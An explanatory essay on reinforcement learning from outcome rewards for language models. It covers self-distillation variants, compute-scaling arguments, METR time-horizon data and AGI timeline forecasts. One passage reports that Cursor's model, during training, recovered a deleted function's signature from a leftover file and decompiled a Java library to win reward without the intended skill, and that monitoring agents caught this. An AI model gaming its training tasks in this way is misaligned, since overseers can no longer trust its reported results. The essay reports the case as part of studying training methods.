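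In the paper that introduced it, DistIL beat GRPO, SDPO and OPSD on science, coding and mathematics. It was also steadier on the science questions than SDPO, whose biology results dropped after about 100 steps. The coding test followed SDPO's set-up, so that result would need repeating on new problems. The paper's proof assumes that the teacher earns at least as much reward as the student, so it gives no guarantee when the teacher has misread the feedback.

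### Keeping the outcome reward

Another response is to let the outcome decide whether to encourage or discourage an attempt, and let the teacher decide only how strongly to adjust each token. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), or RLSD, does this by multiplying GRPO's advantage by a weight:

token's advantage = attempt's advantage × [(1 − λ) + λ × r]

For a failed attempt, r is the student's probability for the token divided by the teacher's, kept within set limits. For a successful attempt, the ratio is inverted. λ sets the teacher's influence. Suppose a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25 and λ is 0.5. If the teacher gives a token half the probability the student does, r is 2 and the token's advantage becomes −0.375. If the teacher gives it twice the probability, r is 0.5 and the advantage becomes about −0.19.

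Because the weight is always positive, a mistaken teacher can put the penalty on the wrong parts of a failed attempt but can't turn it into a reward. However, like GRPO and unlike SDPO, the method learns nothing when every attempt fails.

Results for RLSD are mixed. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared RLSD and SDPO with GRPO on ten reasoning tasks, including questions that require searching for information. RLSD averaged 4 to 5 points below GRPO on all three models they trained, and SDPO averaged about 1 point below.

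Their own method, CRPO, pulls the student towards the teacher only where reading the feedback has not made the teacher much more certain, and pushes it away elsewhere. The idea is that a large jump in certainty means the teacher is copying the solution it was shown. CRPO beat GRPO by 3.1 to 5.8 points without using GRPO's reward in its loss, and adding that reward gained another 1.1 to 1.6 points. However, ARPO, which uses only outcome rewards but explores more after tool calls, came within 1.6 points of CRPO on every model.

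Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, got better results from weighting. A stronger model writes out its reasoning for each problem, the teacher reads it, and the resulting weights apply only to failed attempts. The method improved all four student models with each of three stronger models, by 1.2 to 4.7 points. For one pair, they compared it with the alternatives on three maths contests:

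| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| OPSD, with no outcome reward | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 60.6% |
| RLSD, teacher sees only the answer | 61.7% |
| Bridged Self-Distillation, teacher sees the full reasoning | 63.9% |

The three contests contain 90 problems and the model answered each four times, so the lead over GRPO is about 12 answers out of 360. The student models had at most 4 billion parameters and were trained only on maths. Using the teacher to weight successful attempts as well lowered the score to 61.4%, which suggests that the teacher is more useful for finding mistakes than for reinforcing successful attempts.

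Extra information can also guide the attempts themselves. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) collected 595 maths problems that a model with 7 billion weights had failed 64 times in a row. They added to the prompt the shortest opening of a reference solution that produced at least one success in eight attempts.

A model trained this way may learn to rely on hints that it won't have later. The method therefore multiplies each update by the probability of the attempt without the hint, divided by its probability with the hint. A success that the model could have reached alone keeps most of its credit, while one that mainly copies the hint gets almost none. If a hint raises the pass rate from 1% to 50%, successes get on average 2% of their normal weight (0.01 ÷ 0.50) and failures get 198% (0.99 ÷ 0.50).

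The average score on three sets of maths problems rose from 26.8% to 31.7%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary GRPO. The best rival method using hints without this correction reached 30.3%, so the hints account for more of the gain than the correction does. On two smaller models, with only one training run each, the lead over GRPO was under 2 points. GRPO learns least from problems that a model always fails, so it might have done better with some easier ones mixed in.

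### How much of the reflection proposal has held up?

The claim that an attempt contains useful information missing from its score has held up well. Song and colleagues' comparison with bare "correct" and "incorrect" messages supports it directly, as does SDPO's performance on the problems it practised. Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO on single coding problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 tries. SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a conversation with feedback. Training and testing on the same problem is acceptable there because the only aim is to solve that problem.

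The harder claim to support is that a model that distills reviews of its own attempts into its weights will become better at new problems than one trained on outcomes. For plain self-distillation, the best-controlled tests so far suggest the opposite. The more reliable gains come from methods that keep the outcome reward. In Bridged Self-Distillation and Off-Context GRPO, the extra information is a stronger model's reasoning or a reference solution. Neither method has the model review its own attempt, as Karpathy proposed. CRPO comes closer because its teacher reads the model's own successful attempts and the messages its tools return, but its lead over the best outcome-only method is small.

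Larger models might give different results. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in Hübotter and colleagues' tests, presumably because stronger models interpret feedback better, but those tests used problems the models had practised on. Adhinarta and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion weights. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 are the best-known use of the idea in a commercial model. They are short, apply to a single turn and leave the outcome reward in place. Kaur and colleagues found that a small amount of extra information does less harm than a full solution, which suggests that limiting the hints in this way is sensible.

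## Does the problem worsen on longer tasks, and does it delay AGI?

The reward provides less information per token as tasks get longer, but so far this hasn't slowed progress on long tasks that a program can check. By METR's measurements, models improved at such tasks faster in 2026 than in 2024. They are still clearly weaker on tasks whose results nobody can check quickly, and much of the disagreement about AGI is about whether that gap will close.

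### One bit per month

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit however long the episode is, so making an episode ten times as long cuts the maximum information per token to a tenth. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, training episodes in maths and programming had 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the tasks people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million. At 100 million tokens each, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would total 530 trillion tokens, about 35 times the text that Llama 3 trained on, and the model would have to generate all of them.

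Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative quotes Steve Newman, who writes about AI, on tasks that last a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

Newman's month is the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. If the project is done entirely on a computer, the trainers can therefore collect the one-bit results of many such projects in a week. They can't do this if the result is whether a customer renews a contract next year, because more hardware doesn't shorten the wait.

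The extrapolation is too generous in another respect. Ord assumes that companies train on tasks the model passes about half the time, where a reward provides a full bit. But a set of tasks with an average pass rate of 50% can include many that the model always passes or always fails. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from the first two groups, so trainers have to find the third group to get anything close to one bit.

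The extrapolation also leaves out how many bits a longer task requires. If a model mainly needs to check its work more consistently, a week-long task may require only slightly more bits than an hour-long one. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge or judgement, the task could require far more.

### Ten thousand times the training

Ord's second study, from October 2025, measures results instead of information. It compares how much a model improves from more compute for reinforcement learning with how much it improves from thinking for longer during inference, which is when people use the model.

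Ord used two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1, one plotting AIME scores against training compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord found a later version with relative values, which confirmed that each axis covers a hundredfold range. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

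Ord therefore reads the training line as half as steep. The axes are logarithmic, so half the slope means twice as many factors of ten for the same gain:

required increase in training = (required increase in inference)²

If 100 times more inference takes a model from 20% to 80%, the same gain from reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times more training. A chart from the launch of o3 is roughly consistent with this, since 10,000 times more training raised the score from about 26% to 88%. The 10,000 is rounded, and straight lines through Ord's readings give about 4,300 from the first chart and 7,400 from the second.

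He found the same pattern when comparing finished models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much of this training as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 has a similar lead over o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit this pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much of this training as o3, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that.

Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than its predecessor. Two earlier studies suggest that matching one such step through inference takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord squares that figure to estimate that matching the same step through reinforcement learning would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

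Whether a company can afford such increases depends on how much it already spends. The table applies Ord's rule to a company whose reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as its pretraining, and to one that spends equally on both:

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Inference increase with the same benefit | Total training cost, starting at 1% | Total training cost, starting equal |
|---|---|---|---|
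| 10 times | about 3 times | 1.09 times | 5.5 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2 times | 50 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 100 times | 5,000 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 9,900 times | 500,000 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to the total cost of training. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL training already cost as much as its pre-training. Ord calculated that a further millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used to train Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the one that held them. He expected these cheap gains to run out after one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5.

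The study's results are consistent with the information argument but don't confirm it. If the model always learned 10,000 times less from a token of reinforcement learning than from a token of pretraining, the line on the chart would move to the right and keep its slope. The slope becomes shallower only if the model learns less from each token as training goes on. Longer episodes would cause this, but so would running out of problems that the model sometimes gets right, and OpenAI's charts can't distinguish between these two causes.

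Ord also found that most of the benefit of the first reasoning models came from longer thinking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better than its predecessor at the same length of answer. It improved much more by thinking for about 30 times as many tokens, which reinforcement learning had taught it to use productively. Unlike the one-time cost of training, the cost of those extra tokens recurs every time the model runs.

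### Epoch AI's reply

The main published reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, this often takes less compute than further training. It disagrees about how long the extra cost lasts and how reliable the 10,000 figure is.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a hundred times too much would become affordable in two to three years.

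Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts for one company's models. They can also change with the training method. In one experiment with much less compute, a method called Scaled RL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO. If OpenAI doubled its slope in the same way, Ord's 10,000 would fall to 100 and his million to 1,000. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make the training efficient while it was a tiny part of the total cost.

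Its most important point may be that reinforcement learning lets models complete some tasks, including many of METR's, that the earlier model couldn't complete with any amount of thinking. Ord's exchange rate can't represent this gain. Such tasks usually take more steps, so inference costs rise too, but there is no longer a cheaper alternative to compare them with.

Epoch AI cautions, against its own argument, that much of the saving comes from training small models to imitate large ones, which tends to make the small models brittle, and that benchmarks overstate their abilities. Ord's study still describes OpenAI's early reasoning models on competition maths well, but it is weaker evidence about what happened next.

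### What has happened on long tasks

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the result. Recent figures are:

| Model | When METR or the press reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours |
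| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from The Information's report on METR's 20 November update. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 27-fold in a year and a half.

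Growth also sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the latest models. If the falling information per token were already limiting progress, these times should have lengthened.

Greenblatt had also thought there was a reasonable case that much larger reinforcement learning runs would produce an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours, and he concluded that the larger runs had not produced any very large jumps. Progress had accelerated steadily up to then.

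One forecast can be used to test something close to Ord's argument. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of all compute. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so by Faisal's figure the slowdown had not started by November. The forecast also allows for it to start in 2027.

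Long horizons are hard to measure. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

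Outside checks mostly support the trend but not the exact numbers. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases, so the early part of the trend is a poor guide to the later part.

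A second measure, the Remote Labor Index, relies less on automatic checks. It tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Marking these projects takes judgement, so at least some of what models have learned extends beyond tasks with an answer key.

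Other tests of judgement are less encouraging:

- METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
- Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Its staff found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.
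- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of this difference comes from the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs depend on context and other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

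None of these results isolates the effect of outcome reward, because the large companies rarely publish what produced a gain. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers that have all kept working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and better software around the model. Any of them could have lengthened the horizons. Reinforcement learning may also have changed enough that Karpathy's description no longer fits it well. The results do rule out the strong prediction that the shortage of bits would by now have stopped models from improving on long tasks.

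### Ways round long episodes

Trainers can avoid starting with month-long tasks, for example by splitting a long task into parts with separate rewards. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of 40 independent one-hour parts, and the model gets each one right 98.3% of the time. The model then completes the whole project about half the time, so a single final reward provides one bit. Testing each part separately provides about 0.12 bits per part, or 5 bits in total, and also shows which parts failed.

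Real projects rarely divide into independent parts. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A database design chosen on the first day may pass its own test but make the fourth day's work impossible. Rewarding each part separately would reward that design, and only a test of the finished project would reveal the mistake.

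To train Composer 2.5, Cursor made contained tasks from large projects. An agent removed a feature from a working code base that had many tests, while keeping the rest of the program working. The model being trained then had to rebuild the feature, and its reward was based on the tests. Each episode took place in a realistic project but ended once that one feature was rebuilt. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version.

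Such tasks can leave clues to the answer. In one case the model found a leftover file from a Python tool, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. In another it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct part of a third-party library. Both workarounds would have earned a reward for something other than the intended skill. Cursor caught them with monitoring agents, but artificial tasks on this scale need such checks constantly.

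Difficulty can also rise during training. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, which would have left little to learn from the rewards, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. Raising difficulty gradually can also help a model reach long tasks, as it did when Huang and colleagues' model progressed to longer multiplications.

Mid-training on records of similar work helps too. If it raises the pass rate on a task from 1% to 10%, each episode of reinforcement learning provides about six times as much information. It also works when no program can check the result, as long as somebody has recorded good examples. Cursor's written hints work on single turns, so they don't become less useful as the episode gets longer.

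These methods can be combined, and companies probably do this. But even together, the methods can't easily supply a reward for work whose quality is unclear or takes years to appear. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Trainers could split that work into smaller choices, but they would still have no test for any of them.

### What the forecasts depend on

Karpathy's estimate of a decade rests on much more than the weakness of reinforcement learning. Talking to Patel in October 2025, he compared an agent to an employee or an intern and said that before he would hire one, it would need more intelligence, better use of computers and images, and the ability to remember what people tell it. He said he based the figure on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. The problems seemed "tractable" to him but difficult, and when he averaged it out, "it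 just feels like a decade".

His later praise for the training method doesn't contradict the forecast. He was praising progress on work that tests can check, and his list of missing abilities covers much more.

Ord thinks timelines should be longer than they would be if compute still produced as much progress as it used to, but he doesn't give a date. His argument holds only if the half-slope persists and no new way of turning compute into ability replaces pretraining. He allows for progress from better methods, but Epoch AI thinks he underestimates it. Ord has since looked at how the cost of running models on METR's tasks rises as horizons lengthen. Epoch AI objects that he included only models that were the best available when released, so the comparison misses how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper.

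Patel has changed his forecast the most. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He took companies' spending on practice environments as a sign that a model able to learn on the job was not close. His forecast assumed that AGI requires such a learner and that outcome training would not produce one. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The change came as METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Faster research is a separate route to a better learner, because AI systems could help invent one.

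Two of the founders of DeepMind expect AGI sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years. Digg reported that in late November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. For either forecast to come true, the abilities that tests can't easily reward must also arrive within a few years, whether through better training or by carrying over from checkable work.

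Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. The final result is easy to check, because the theory correctly predicts the orbit of Mercury, but the work leading up to it consists almost entirely of judgements that no program could have graded.

The shortest forecasts rely on AI research speeding up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define replacement as the point where a company would choose its AI researchers with no people over the best human team with no AI. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by a pace anywhere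 from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

Much of AI research suits outcome training because a program can compare the numerical results of experiments. Outcome training does not suit deciding which experiments are worth running, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Lifland and colleagues' forecast depends on that weakness either disappearing soon or mattering less than the speed of the rest of the research. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 slightly below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's estimate.

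Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By Faisal's figure, it had reached about 40 by November. Todd scored a range of forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone, including expert forecasters and AI researchers, had underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years slipped in the same proportion, it would become two to nine years, and nine years from 2026 is the end of Karpathy's decade. But Todd's results come from much shorter predictions, most of which concerned the abilities that companies were working hardest to improve.

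In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, so a model could pass every test for AGI years before it changed most jobs. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

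Their argument about the pace of change depends on institutions remaining slow, whether or not training improves. The chasm is easier to test. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which people have to judge, have risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so models are improving on at least some work that a program can't mark. The chasm could still be growing if models are improving faster on work that a program can check, as METR's and Epoch AI's tests of judgement suggest.
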